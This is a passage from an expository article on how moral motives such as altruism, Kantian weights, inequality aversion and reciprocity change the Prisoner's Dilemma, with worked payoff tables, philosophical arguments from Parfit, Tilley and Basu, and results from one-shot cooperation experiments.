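When both players make the same choice, the actual and imagined payoffs are equal, so mutual cooperation is still worth 3 and mutual defection 1. If Row defects against a cooperator, Row's payoff combines the actual 5 with an imagined 1. Row cooperates with a cooperator if κ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/2, and with a defector if κ ≥ (P − S)/(R − S) = 1/3. Between these values the game is Chicken. With κ = 0.4, for example, exploiting a cooperator is worth 3.4, mutual cooperation 3, cooperating alone 1.2 and mutual defection 1.

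Binmore's objection to Kant doesn't count against this model, because κ describes what Row cares about, not what Row expects Column to do.

Cooperating with a cooperator requires a Kantian weight of 1/2 or an altruism weight of 2/3. Alger and Weibull explain in the 2017 paper that an altruist is deterred from defecting by the other player's loss, R − S, which is 3 here, while a Kantian is deterred by the difference in payoff between defecting alone and defecting together, T − P, which is 4. Against a defector, altruism has the lower threshold, 1/4 compared with 1/3 for the Kantian weight. With R = 4 and P = 2, the two Kantian thresholds swap, as the altruist's do, becoming 1/3 against a cooperator and 1/2 against a defector. Kantian weights between these thresholds produce an assurance game.

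These thresholds hold only if players have to cooperate or defect outright. If they can randomize, a Kantian judges each probability of cooperating by imagining that both players use it. If κ = 1/2 and the partner is certain to cooperate, cooperating and defecting are each worth 3 to Row, but tossing a coin is worth 3.125. This is the average of Row's actual expected payoff from the coin, which is 4, and the expected payoff if both players tossed one, which is 2.25.

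The 2013 paper works out what two equally Kantian players do in this case, using payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2, each 2 higher than in the original. Both always defect if κ is at most 1/4 and always cooperate if it is at least 2/3. In between, each cooperates with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ), which is 2/3 when κ = 1/2. The thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 are the same as the altruist's, so the Kantian's apparent advantage in reaching full cooperation disappears once players can randomize.

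### The donation game and the lake

Many theoretical models use the donation game, in which each player can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, where b is greater than c. Its payoffs are T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c (T − R = P − S = c) and raises the other's by b.

In a donation game, both altruism thresholds and both Kantian thresholds equal c/b, and a felt cost of defecting has to be at least c whether the other player cooperates or defects. Binmore's example of the two pots of money is a donation game, since each player can give up $1 to hand the other $2. Regardless of what Bob does, Alice gives if her altruism weight or her Kantian weight is above 1/2 and takes if it is below. Neither motive has an intermediate range that leads to Chicken or an assurance game. This makes the donation game easy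 to analyse, but conclusions about altruism drawn from it may not hold for other Prisoner's Dilemmas.

The same calculation applies to the ten-boat lake. A crew that overfishes gains $70 and costs each of the other nine crews $30, or $270 in total. An altruistic crew therefore keeps to the limit if a ≥ 70/270, about 0.26.

The Kantian version needs a rule for many players. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) gives one for consumers whose purchases affect the environment. Each person imagines that each of the others, independently, switches to that person's choice with probability κ. A crew considering overfishing therefore imagines that, on average, 9κ more of the other crews would overfish if it did than if it kept to the limit. Each of those crews would cost it $30, for an average loss of $270κ. This loss cancels the $70 gain from overfishing when κ reaches about 0.26, so the threshold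 is again 0.26.

With a hundred boats and the same total damage, the private gain from overfishing rises to $97 and the harm to the others to $297. The threshold for both weights rises fairly little, to about 0.33, even though the lake has ten times as many boats. Alger and Weibull (2017) also find that if a and κ are equal, altruists and Kantians contribute the same amount in equilibrium in a public goods game where each extra contribution adds less than the one before.

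### A bonus for mutual cooperation

A strong enough felt cost, altruism weight or Kantian weight makes cooperation dominant, but there are other moral motives that never do. Suppose Row gets extra satisfaction from cooperating with someone who cooperates too, perhaps from the joint success or from having kept faith with a partner who did the same. The mutual-cooperation bonus m enters only one cell:

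| Bonus m | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3 + m | 0 |
| Row defects | 5 | 1 |

Row cooperates with a cooperator if the bonus m is at least T − R = 2. Against a defector, Row gets 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, whatever the size of m, and so defects. If m is above 2, Row has what Sen called the assurance ranking.

### Inequality aversion

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike unequal outcomes, and usually dislike them more when they have less than others. In the two-player version, a person's utility is their own payoff, minus an envy weight e times how far they are behind, minus a guilt weight h times how far they are ahead.

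| Envy weight e, guilt weight h | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3 | −5e |
| Row defects | 5 − 5h | 1 |

Row cooperates with a cooperator if 5 − 5h ≤ 3, which requires a guilt weight h of at least (T − R)/(T − S) = 0.4. Hashidate gives the same threshold. Row never cooperates with a defector, because defecting yields 1 and an equal outcome, while cooperating yields 0 and leaves Row 5 points behind.

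Fehr and Schmidt assumed that h is no greater than e and is less than 1. With h = 1, someone who was ahead would gain nothing from keeping an extra dollar. With both weights at 0.5, Row gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 2.5 from exploiting a cooperator, but −2.5 from cooperating alone. Misplaced trust therefore hurts people who dislike inequality more than it hurts selfish people, since Row would lose 3.5 by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting, while a selfish player would lose only 1.

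Other models of a concern for equality lead to the same kind of game. In a model by Bolton and Ockenfels, people care about their own payoff and their share of the total. Against a defector, defecting gives Row both more money and an equal share. Capraro and colleagues describe people who care only about whichever player is worse off as Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. Their utility is the lower of the two payoffs, so mutual cooperation is worth 3, mutual defection 1, and each one-sided outcome 0. Even they defect against a defector, because 1 is better than 0.

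A model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin includes both altruism and inequality aversion as special cases. When payoffs are unequal, people put one weight on the other player's payoff if they are ahead and another if they are behind, and the remaining weight on their own. With the original numbers, Row cooperates with a cooperator if the weight when ahead is at least 0.4. Row cooperates with a defector if the weight when behind is at least 0.2, which requires Row to care about someone who is doing better at Row's expense. Fehr and Schmidt's envy amounts to a negative weight when behind, so it rules out cooperating with a defector.

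### Reciprocity

Most people care about others' motives as well as the outcome. *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin, 1993) assumes that people will make sacrifices to help those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind, and that they become less willing to do either as the sacrifice grows.

Rabin measures kindness by comparing what a player gives the other with what they could have given. If Column cooperates, Row can leave Column with 3 or with 0, and the midpoint is 1.5. By cooperating, Row gives Column 1.5 more than the midpoint. Dividing by the range of 3 makes Row's kindness 1/2, and defecting would make it −1/2. If Column defects, Row can leave Column with 5 or with 1, and the same calculation again gives 1/2 for cooperating and −1/2 for defecting. Row's utility is then:

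utility = own payoff + other's perceived kindness × (1 + own kindness)

Because kindness has upper and lower limits, it matters how large the material stakes are. Multiply all the payoffs by a number X:

| Reciprocity at stakes X | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3X + 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Row defects | 5X + 0.25 | X − 0.25 |

Row cooperates with a cooperator if 2X ≤ 0.5, which means X is at most 1/4. Rabin gets the same limit for a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 6X, 4X, X and 0. Row defects against a defector at any stakes, since both self-interest and resentment favour it. The game is therefore an assurance game when the stakes are small, but remains a Prisoner's Dilemma when they are larger, including at the original X = 1. Rabin doesn't say how much money a unit of X stands for, so the limit of 1/4 can't be converted into a sum of money.

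Raising the stakes weakens some moral motives but not others. If all the payoffs were ten times as large, the thresholds for the altruism weight, the Kantian weight and the guilt weight would stay the same, because they are ratios. A felt cost or a mutual-cooperation bonus would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect.

Rabin argues that no fixed table of utilities can represent reciprocity in general. In his example, a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to go to the opera or a boxing match. The man prefers the opera and thinks the woman will go to the boxing. If he also thinks she expects him there, he sees nothing hostile in her choice and goes too. If he thinks she expects him at the opera and is going to the boxing anyway, he may go to the opera out of spite. Her action and the material payoffs are the same in both cases, but his preference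 depends on what he thinks she intends.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a payoff table can represent Rabin's fairness motive as long as neither player randomizes, because cooperating always counts as kind and defecting as unkind. The table no longer works if the other player can't defect. If the authorities force Column to cooperate, Column is not doing Row a favour, so in Rabin's model Row defects however small the stakes. If Row simply received a bonus above 2 for mutual cooperation, Row would still cooperate.

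Rabin also uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to argue that altruism cannot explain why people cooperate when they expect cooperation and defect when they expect defection. With his payoffs, an altruist who would give up 2X to bring a cooperator 4X would surely give up X to bring a defector 5X. His argument holds for those payoffs but not for every Prisoner's Dilemma. With T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria for two people who each value the other's payoff half as much as their own, even if neither cares about the other's intentions.

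### Motives, thresholds and resulting games

The motives differ most in whether cooperation depends on what a player expects the other to do. People with a strong enough felt cost, altruism weight or Kantian weight cooperate whatever they expect. People motivated by a mutual-cooperation bonus, inequality aversion or Rabin's reciprocity, however strongly, cooperate only if they think the other is likely enough to cooperate too. The thresholds in the table are for players who choose outright, with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, except that the logarithmic version adds 1 to each payoff and the reciprocity version multiplies each by X.

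| Motive | Cooperates with a cooperator if | Cooperates with a defector if | Resulting game as the motive gets stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt cost of defecting | g ≥ T − R = 2 | g ≥ P − S = 1 | Chicken, then cooperation dominant |
| Altruism | a ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3 | a ≥ (P − S)/(T − P) = 1/4 | Chicken, then cooperation dominant |
| Kantian weight | κ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/2 | κ ≥ (P − S)/(R − S) = 1/3 | Chicken, then cooperation dominant |
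| Altruism on logarithms | a ≥ 0.29 | a ≥ 0.63 | Assurance game, then cooperation dominant |
| Mutual-cooperation bonus | m ≥ T − R = 2 | Never | Assurance game |
| Inequality aversion | Guilt weight ≥ (T − R)/(T − S) = 0.4 | Never | Assurance game |
| Reciprocity (Rabin) | Stakes X ≤ 1/4 | Never | Assurance game if the stakes are small enough |

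## Dilemmas that arise among altruists and moral agents

Two people who are altruistic enough can avoid a dilemma that selfish people would face, but moral concern can also create a dilemma where selfish people would have none.

### Altruists who give too much

The philosopher John Tilley (1999), in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, describes a game between two people, Hester and Lester. He gives only the sums of money, but one can picture each starting with $20, which they can keep or give to the other. If both give, each loses a dollar.

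| Money | Lester keeps | Lester gives |
|---|---|---|
| Hester keeps | 20, 20 | 40, 0 |
| Hester gives | 0, 40 | 19, 19 |

Two selfish people have no difficulty deciding what to do here. Hester and Lester are each better off keeping their own money whatever the other does, so they end up with $20 each.

Now suppose each weights their own gain at 0.45 and the other's satisfaction at 0.55, and a dollar brings either of them one unit of satisfaction. If Hester keeps her money and Lester gives his away, her utility is 0.45 × 40 + 0.55 × 0 = 18, and his is 0.45 × 0 + 0.55 × 40 = 22.

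| Utilities with weights of 0.45 and 0.55 | Lester keeps | Lester gives |
|---|---|---|
| Hester keeps | 20, 20 | 18, 22 |
| Hester gives | 22, 18 | 19, 19 |

Giving now dominates for both of them (22 against 20, and 19 against 18). So they both give and each gets 19, although both would prefer the 20 they would each get if neither gave. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which giving takes the place of defecting.

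Hester and Lester care more about each other than about themselves, which is unusual. But people who care slightly less about others than about themselves can also face a dilemma. For example, two people with an altruism weight of 0.9 and material payoffs of T = 50, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −47 have utilities of 7.7 for defecting alone, 5.7 for mutual cooperation, 1.9 for mutual defection and −2 for cooperating alone, so they both defect.

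Tilley says that altruism in general does not prevent Prisoner's Dilemmas, and would not even if everyone were intensely altruistic, but that at least one specific form of altruism does.

### Equal weights

The form he has in mind gives equal weight to both people. If Hester and Lester each use weights of 0.5, each one's utility is half the total, so their utilities are always equal. In the game above, each one's utility is 20 unless both give, when it is 19. Hester no longer has a reason to give, because she is indifferent if Lester keeps his money and does better by keeping hers if he gives.

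Two people who rank all the outcomes alike can't be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever the payoffs, because in that game the outcome where Row alone defects is Row's best and Column's worst.

Tilley calls this remedy very tenuous, because a shift from 0.5 to 0.55 was enough to bring the dilemma back. Any altruism weight other than exactly 1 allows a dilemma for some set of payoffs, but the closer the weight is to 1, the more unequal the payoffs have to be. With a weight of 0.9, the players' material payoffs when one cooperates and the other defects must differ by more than 19 times the difference between R and P. With Tilley's weights the factor is 10, and in his example the players' payoffs differ by $40 while R and P differ by $1. Nearly impartial people will therefore escape most dilemmas, but not all.

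Equal weights can also make things harder. In Tilley's second example, Hester and Lester get $9 each if they both keep their money and $9 each if they both give. If only one gives, the giver gets nothing and the other gets $10. Selfish players both keep their money, since keeping is dominant. For impartial altruists, both players' utilities are:

| Utilities with equal weights | Lester keeps | Lester gives |
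|---|---|---|
| Hester keeps | 9 | 5 |
| Hester gives | 5 | 9 |

The game now has two equilibria, and neither choice is dominant. Hester wants to do whatever Lester does, but she can't work out from the game what that will be. If each tossed a coin, they would get the worse result half the time. They could solve the problem by talking beforehand, but Tilley assumes that they can't communicate.

Impartial players can do worse than players who put others first. Almeida (1999), in *Too Much (And Not Enough) of a Good Thing*, describes a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0. Weighting both players' payoffs equally turns it into an assurance game in which mutual cooperation is worth 4, mutual defection 3 and either one-sided outcome 2.5, so impartial players might both defect. Players who give the other's payoff a weight of 0.61 and their own 0.39 will cooperate whatever they expect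 the other to do. In other games, such as Hester and Lester's, selfish players are the ones sure to reach the better outcome. Almeida concludes that how well a group does depends on which games it faces.

### Parents who favour their own children

Most people believe they owe more to their own children, friends, patients or clients than to strangers. The British philosopher Derek Parfit asked in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (1979) whether this common-sense morality could defeat its own aims, and he gave a full argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

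In Parfit's most extreme case, two strangers each have four children in mortal danger. Each parent can save either one of their own children or three of the other's, and the parents can't communicate. The table gives the number of Row's children who survive, followed by the number of Column's.

| Children who survive | Column saves three of Row's | Column saves one of their own |
|---|---|---|
| Row saves three of Column's | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
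| Row saves one of their own | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Column does, one more of Row's children survives if Row saves one of their own. The same is true for Column. If both parents put their own children first, two children survive. If neither does, six survive, and each parent has three living children rather than one.

Neither parent is selfish, yet their payoffs have the order of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The dilemma arises even if the parents care about other people's children, as long as each values a stranger's child less than a third as much as their own.

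Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person are achieved less well than if nobody had followed it. He thinks cases with only two parents are rare but versions with many people are common. If the ten crews on the lake are fishing to feed their children, each crew can feed its own children better by overfishing, but all the children eat less if every crew does so. Similarly, if the two prisoners' lawyers decide whether their clients confess, and each lawyer does the best for their own client, both clients will get longer sentences.

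People have sometimes used the Prisoner's Dilemma to argue that morality beats self-interest on self-interest's own terms, since moral people end up better off. Parfit thinks this argument backfires. The theory that each person should pursue their own interest is also collectively self-defeating, but it is only about what is rational for each individual, and each individual does gain by following it. Morality, on most views, is about how we should all act, so it is a much more serious objection to a morality if it fails when we all follow it.

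### Parfit's revision and the replies

Parfit proposes to revise common-sense morality only where it is self-defeating. In those cases everyone should ideally do what best achieves each person's aims, so the two parents should save each other's children. If some people won't do their part, each person should still do theirs as long as enough others will. "Enough" is the smallest number of contributors for whom the joint effort is better than nobody contributing.

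On the lake, at least four crews must keep to the limit for those crews to do better than if all ten overfished. If four keep to it and six overfish, each of the four is $180 worse off than if everyone had kept to it, whereas each crew loses $200 when all ten overfish. If only three keep to the limit, they lose $210 each. But even when four or more crews keep to the limit, any one of them could make another $70 for its children by overfishing. Love for their own children would therefore not keep them to the limit, which is why Parfit thinks they need a moral rule.

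Parfit makes an exception for the parents whose children are about to die. Someone who could let their own child die to save three strangers might not be able to love their children as parents should. He thinks it is better on the whole for parents to keep this love, even though in this case four people die because of it. He makes no such exception for governments, which he thinks should be able to stop favouring their own citizens when that would be better for the citizens of every country.

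The main reply is that common-sense morality needs no revision, because it already has rules that prevent self-defeat. Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, lists four philosophers who have argued this and notes that Parfit made a significant concession to them in 1986. Parfit's own book partly supports this reply. He says that if the parents could talk, common-sense morality would tell them to promise to save each other's children, provided that both promised, and then to keep their word. This seems a good answer for fishing crews, who can meet and make an agreement, but it is less convincing for two strangers who cannot exchange promises.

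Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, replies more radically that being self-defeating is no reason to reject a theory, because the theory can still be consistent, guide people's actions and give us a standard for criticising them. He admits that this sounds odd, and imagines a commune's founder who concedes that everyone would do far better under a rival's plan but insists that each member ought to follow the founder's. Even if Fullhart is right about what makes a theory acceptable, parents who follow common-sense morality in Parfit's case will still save two children when they could have saved six.

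### The Samaritan's Curse

The dilemmas so far have set back the aims of the players or their children. In *The Samaritan's Curse*, the economist Kaushik Basu (2020) constructs a game in which two players start to care about a poor bystander and the bystander ends up poorer. The players, Row and Column, each choose A, B or C, and the bystander makes no choice. The table gives the incomes of Row, Column and the bystander, in that order.

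| Incomes in dollars | Column: A | Column: B | Column: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: A | 102, 102, 20 | 80, 120, 4 | 108, 108, 0 |
| Row: B | 120, 80, 4 | 104, 104, 6 | 80, 102, 10 |
| Row: C | 108, 108, 0 | 102, 80, 10 | 106, 106, 4 |

If the players are selfish and don't choose at random, the only equilibrium is for both to choose B. Each gets $104, and the bystander gets $6. A good Samaritan then comes to town and points out that if both chose A, each would lose only $2 and the bystander would gain $14. The players are persuaded. From now on each of them values a dollar for the poor bystander as much as a dollar of their own, but still gives no weight to the other player, who is rich. Row's utilities are now:

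| Row's income plus the bystander's | Column: A | Column: B | Column: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: A | 122 | 84 | 108 |
| Row: B | 124 | 110 | 90 |
| Row: C | 108 | 112 | 110 |

The Samaritan hoped that both would choose A, but that outcome isn't stable. If Column chooses A, Row can gain $18 by switching to B, which outweighs the bystander's loss of $16.

They will not stay at B either. If Row switches from B to C, Row loses $2 and the bystander gains $4, so Row thinks the switch worthwhile. It also costs Column $24, which Row ignores. Column's utility is now only 90. If Column switches to C as well, it rises to 110, but the bystander's income falls from $10 to $4. If we again leave random choice aside, the only equilibrium is for both to choose C. The two rich players now get $106 each, $2 more than when they were selfish, and the bystander gets $2 less.

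Basu says that moral individuals have made the group's behaviour more immoral. This is true if we judge the group by what happens to the bystander. But the outcome is as good as the old one by the players' new standard, since each player's income and the bystander's add up to 110 in both cases. The players fail to get the 122 that each could have had if both had chosen A.

Basu argues that truly moral players who noticed the problem couldn't avoid it for long by going back to acting selfishly, because a player who was sure that the other would choose B would want to switch to C for the bystander's sake. He suggests outlawing B and C, in the hope that people will come to see obeying the law as a moral duty, as many do with paying income tax. He admits that people might never see a rule invented for one unusual game that way, and he leaves open how often such games occur.

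Basu attributes the problem to the players' lack of concern for each other. If each also counted the other's income, both would be trying to maximize the same total, which is 224 if both choose A. Neither could raise that total by switching alone, so both choosing A would be an equilibrium. Basu points out that the best outcome is an equilibrium in any game where all players rank the outcomes the same way, because nobody can gain by switching. But the players may not reach it. If both choose B, the total is 214, and either player would lower it by switching alone, so they could remain stuck there.

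### Shared aims and personal aims

Philosophers call an aim agent-neutral if it is the same for everyone, such as the aim that children should not starve. An aim is agent-relative if it refers to the person who has it, such as the aim that *my* children should not starve. Tilley's lopsided altruists, Parfit's parents and Basu's players all have agent-relative aims. Hester wants Lester to be rich and Lester wants Hester to be rich, so they disagree about who should get the $40 just as two selfish people would.

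An agent-relative aim can also concern what a person does. Hammerton discusses an example by Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau in which Charlie and Debbie will each kill three children unless something stops them. Each has one dose of a drug that would prevent one of their own killings if they took it, or two of the other's if they gave it away. If each aims to kill as few people as possible, each takes the drug and kills two. If each gave the drug to the other, each would kill only one. Someone who wanted fewer children to die, no matter who killed them, would give the drug away whatever the other did.

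Agent-relative aims, which differ from person to person, can create a dilemma but don't always do so. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two people who give each other's payoff 0.7 times the weight of their own will cooperate, even though their aims still differ. Players are certain to avoid the dilemma in every game only if they rank the outcomes alike.

Every player also has to share the ranking. In one of Almeida's examples, Row and Column are impartial between themselves, but a third player is selfish and defects. Row and Column then get 3 each if they both cooperate and 4 each if they both defect. Two selfish players would be sure to get 4 each, but the impartial pair could end up with 3 each because mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria for them.

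Concern for one's own group has the same limitation. Suppose that the ten boats on the lake come from five villages with two boats each, and that every crew cares as much about the other crew from its village as about itself, but not at all about the rest. Overfishing brings a crew $100 and costs its village $60, so the village gains $40 overall and all ten crews overfish, as they would if they were selfish. If the boats came from two villages of five instead, overfishing would cost the crew's village $150, so every crew would keep to the limit.

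## What experiments show about people's motives

Everyday behavior doesn't show which of these motives people have, if any, because even a selfish person will cooperate if they expect to meet the other person again or want a good reputation. Experimenters therefore have strangers play once for money, without letting them find out who their partner is. Anyone who cooperates under these conditions earns less than they could have and gets nothing for it later.

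Defection is harder to interpret, because someone who defects when both players choose at the same time may be selfish, or may have the preferences of an assurance game and expect the other player to defect. A sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying, separates these possibilities. The second mover already knows the first mover's choice and can't influence it, so the reply depends only on how the second mover ranks the two remaining outcomes.

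### Four kinds of second mover

In *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020) analysed a game that 96 students played in Zürich in 2003. Two cooperators earned 30 points each and two defectors earned 10 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 5. Ten points were worth 3 Swiss francs, so exploiting a cooperator earned a student an extra 6 francs and cost the cooperator 7.50. Before knowing whether they would move first or second, each student chose a first move and a reply to each possible first move. They then estimated how likely others were to cooperate in reply to each first move, and earned more for accurate estimates.

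A student's two replies show which game they were in once all their motives count:

| Replies as second mover | Students | Game, with all motives counted | Share who cooperated as first mover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 45 (47%) | Prisoner's Dilemma | 29% |
| Match the first mover | 36 (38%) | Assurance game | 92% |
| Always cooperate | 9 (9%) | Cooperation dominant | 78% |
| Do the opposite of the first mover | 6 (6%) | Chicken | 17% |

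In Binmore's sense of the term, then, about half of these students were in a Prisoner's Dilemma and the other half were not.

The 36 students who matched the first mover are conditional cooperators, and ordinary altruism cannot explain their behavior. With these payoffs, it takes an altruism weight of 0.8 to cooperate with a cooperator but only 0.125 to cooperate with a defector, so anyone altruistic enough to return cooperation would also cooperate with a defector. Altruists with weights between 0.125 and 0.8 would do the opposite of the first mover, and only six students did that.

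First moves reveal much less about motives. Overall, 47% of the students would have cooperated if the first mover cooperated, and 16% if the first mover defected. At those rates, a first mover earned 16.7 points on average by cooperating and 16.3 by defecting, so even a selfish student who guessed the rates correctly would have cooperated first. Some of the 13 students who cooperated first but always defected as second movers may have reasoned this way.

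### Which utility function fits

Miettinen and colleagues compared six utility functions. For each student, they checked whether a function could produce all three of the student's choices, given the student's stated beliefs. They assumed that students who made the same three choices had the same weights, and picked the weights that fitted the most students. They later repeated the comparison with students sorted into four groups by their second-mover replies alone.

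| Utility function | Students fitted (eight groups) | Students fitted (four groups) | Score adjusted for looseness (four groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 28% | 28% | 0.16 |
| Altruism | 44% | 40% | 0.02 |
| Inequality aversion | 60% | 53% | 0.28 |
| Charness and Rabin, outcomes only | 82% | 76% | 0.26 |
| Charness and Rabin, with reciprocity | 83% | 76% | 0.26 |
| Kantian weight | 83% | 70% | 0.33 |

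Only 27 students made choices consistent with self-interest, although 45 always defected as second movers. The remaining 18 of these 45 chose a first move that, by their own estimates, would have earned them less on average.

A function can achieve a high percentage in the first two columns just by allowing many different choices. One that allowed every possible choice would fit all 96 students and predict nothing. The Kantian function has some of this looseness. With a Kantian weight of at least 0.8, the best plan is to cooperate first and then match the other player, whatever one believes about others. The function therefore fits all 33 students who did this, and would have fitted them whatever beliefs they had stated. Inequality aversion is easier to contradict, because it implies that these students should cooperate first only if they think the other player is likely enough to cooperate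 in return. It fits 18 of the 33.

Reinhard Selten and Wilhelm Krischker proposed the adjusted score, which is the share of students a function fits minus the share of possible results it allows. A function scores 0 if it fits only as many students as expected from the share of results it allows. The Kantian function scores highest, and altruism scores close to 0.

The ranking of the functions depends on the method. In a standard statistical comparison with four groups, the two Charness and Rabin functions did best. When everyone had to share one set of weights, inequality aversion did best, and the estimated Kantian and altruism weights were both zero. Three choices each from 96 students are too few to show which of the leading functions is right, but altruism came last or close to last every time.

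### What it costs to return cooperation

Two later experiments varied the payoffs. In *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schneider and Shields (2022) had 150 undergraduates in California play six games for dollars, both simultaneously and in sequence. In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) had 136 people in Tilburg, in the Netherlands, play six sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas and twelve other games for points worth 17 euro cents each. The "price" in the table is what a second mover gives up by returning cooperation, divided by what the first mover gains from it. It is also the minimum weight that an altruistic second mover must put on the first mover's payoff, relative to their own, to return cooperation. The table leaves out two Californian games in which mutual cooperation paid the players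 unequally.

| Place | T, R, P, S | Price | Cooperate after cooperation | Cooperate after defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zürich | 50, 30, 10, 5 | 0.80 | 47% | 16% |
| California | 7, 3, 2, 1 | 2.00 | 30% | 6% |
| California | 7, 4, 2, 1 | 1.00 | 39% | 5% |
| California | 35, 20, 10, 5 | 1.00 | 37% | 3% |
| California | 7, 6, 2, 1 | 0.20 | 57% | 4% |
| Tilburg | 90, 45, 15, 10 | 1.29 | 15% | 10% |
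| Tilburg | 90, 55, 20, 10 | 0.78 | 20% | 6% |
| Tilburg | 90, 65, 25, 10 | 0.45 | 31% | 3% |
| Tilburg | 80, 65, 25, 20 | 0.33 | 29% | 13% |
| Tilburg | 90, 75, 30, 10 | 0.23 | 40% | 1% |
| Tilburg | 80, 75, 30, 20 | 0.09 | 50% | 4% |

In both the California and Tilburg experiments, more people returned cooperation when doing so cost them less, with one small exception. But many people wouldn't return it even when it cost them very little. In the Californian game with R = 6, 43% of second movers chose $7 over $6, although their partner had cooperated and would get $1 instead of $6 as a result.

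The same game gives the clearest evidence of what kind of motive people have. Cooperating costs the second mover $1 and gives the partner $5 more, whether the partner cooperated or defected. Someone who puts a fixed weight on the partner's payoff, or has a fixed dislike of defecting, should therefore cooperate in both cases or in neither. Yet 57% cooperated after cooperation and only 4% after defection. For most of those who cooperated, the motive must depend on what the partner did or on how the two payoffs compare, as in reciprocity, inequality aversion or an extra value placed on mutual cooperation.

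When the payoffs were multiplied by five, from 7, 4, 2 and 1 to 35, 20, 10 and 5, the share of people who returned cooperation fell only from 39% to 37%. If people returned cooperation because doing so gave them a bonus worth a fixed dollar amount, that bonus would have to exceed $3 in the smaller game and $15 in the larger one. It could therefore explain the result only if few people had a bonus between $3 and $15. Inequality aversion explains the result more easily, because its threshold is a ratio, which doesn't change when every payoff is multiplied by five.

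Schneider and Shields conclude that inequality aversion is the main motive. They compared a game in which mutual cooperation paid each player $4 with one in which it paid one player $4 and the other $6. When both players chose at the same time, those who would get $4 cooperated 37% of the time in the equal game but only 24% in the unequal one. This is good evidence against a simple concern for the total payoff, which would have led to more cooperation in the unequal game. But among second movers whose partner had already cooperated, the rates were much closer, at 37% in the equal game and 35% in the unequal one. Part of the larger difference in the simultaneous game may therefore come from what players expected their partners to do.

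### Greed, fear and the gain from cooperating

Far more data exist on simultaneous games. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) combined 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. Mengel measured temptation as (T − R)/T and risk as (P − S)/P. Risk best explained differences in cooperation rates between one-shot games, while temptation best explained those between games repeated a known number of times. Women cooperated more than men when risk was low and less when it was high.

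Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* that the one-shot result depends on which games are included. Some games in Mengel's data did not satisfy T > R > P > S, or gave a higher total payoff when only one player defected than when both cooperated. When Gächter and colleagues excluded these games and controlled for the gain from mutual cooperation, (R − P)/R, neither risk nor temptation had a significant effect.

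They then ran three experiments of their own with 1,993 people. In one, each person played eight games that independently varied risk, temptation and the gain from cooperating, and learned no results until the end. Cooperation rose with the gain and fell with temptation, but did not change systematically with risk. When each person played only one of the eight games, only the gain had a significant effect. People seem to pay attention to temptation mainly when they can compare several games.

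The effect of the gain makes sense if people's motives have thresholds that are ratios of payoff differences. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and T and R then rise by 3, to 8 and 6. A player still gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector, so a fixed dislike of defecting would have to be just as strong as before to make the player cooperate. But the altruism weight needed to cooperate with a cooperator falls from 2/3 to 1/3, the Kantian weight from 1/2 to 2/7, and the guilt weight from 0.4 to 0.25. Experiments with simultaneous games can't show that this is the whole explanation, since a larger gain might also lead people to expect more cooperation from others.

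### A small Kantian weight alongside other motives

Most people probably have more than one motive. Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated how much weight each of their Tilburg participants gave to envy at being behind, guilt at being ahead, and Kantian morality. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemmas, each person played six trust games and six ultimatum games, in which one player proposes a split and the other can accept or reject it. Everyone chose for both roles and stated what they expected others to do.

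The trust games help to distinguish a Kantian from someone who cares only about outcomes. In one, the first mover can end the game with 30 points each or hand control to the second mover, who can either share, giving both players 50, or keep 90 and leave the first mover 10. Suppose the first mover is sure that the other will keep the 90, and the experimenter raises the payoff from sharing to 70 each. A first mover who cares only about outcomes won't change their choice, because they still expect only 10 points from handing over control. A Kantian who would share as second mover might now hand over control, because they consider what would happen if the other player followed the same plan.

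To estimate the weights, van Leeuwen and Alger assumed that people usually, but not always, choose the strategy with the highest utility, and looked for the weights that made each person's choices most probable. They set aside 24 people whose estimated weights were implausibly large and sorted the remaining 112 into two or three types.

| Model | Share of people | Envy weight | Guilt weight | Kantian weight |
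|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | 62% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| | 38% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Three types | 48% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| | 17% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| | 36% | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

The types differ mainly in how much they dislike being ahead. In the two-type model, people in the smaller group planned to defect in every position in 84% of their Prisoner's Dilemmas, while people in the larger group did so in 40%.

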